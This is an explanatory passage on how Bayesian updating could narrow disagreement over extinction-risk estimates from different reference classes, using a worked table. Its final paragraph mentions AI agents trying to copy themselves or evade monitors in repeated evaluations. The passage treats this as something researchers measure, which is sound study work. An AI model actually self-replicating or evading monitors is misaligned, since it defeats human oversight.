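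In principle, people who start from different reference classes should come closer together as evidence arrives. Bayes' rule describes how:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The *likelihood ratio* is how probable the evidence is if the catastrophe is coming, divided by how probable it is otherwise. The table starts from Freitas-Groff's weighted averages for extinction within 50 years and updates them separately on each of two pieces of evidence.

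The first piece of evidence is ten years without a catastrophe. If extinction is coming and is equally likely in each of the 50 years, the chance of ten safe years at the start is 80%, compared with 100% if it is not coming, so the likelihood ratio is 0.8. The second is a hypothetical warning sign that is three times as likely to appear if extinction is coming as if it is not.

| Reference class | Starting estimate | After ten safe years | After the warning sign |
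|---|---|---|---|
| Known threats, such as asteroids | 0.005% | 0.004% | 0.02% |
| Threatening inventions | 3.9% | 3.2% | 11% |
| Arrival of a more capable species | 6.7% | 5.4% | 18% |

The highest starting estimate is over 1,000 times the lowest, and it still is after either update. The ten safe years barely change the estimates. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a forum post, argues that this is typical of unprecedented disasters, because both optimists and pessimists expect ordinary years before one. The two sides may even update in opposite directions on the same evidence. If an AI finds many software flaws, one person may see a dangerous ability, while another may see a warning that will prompt governments to act.

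Reaching even odds would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 19,000 when starting from the lowest estimate, and 14 when starting from the highest. Evidence about individual steps may be easier to agree on than evidence about the final outcome. Researchers can have an AI agent try to copy itself or evade a monitor thousands of times, count the successes, and repeat the test when defences change. They cannot test irreversible harm to a civilisation this way, so any estimate for the whole chain will still rest partly on judgement.
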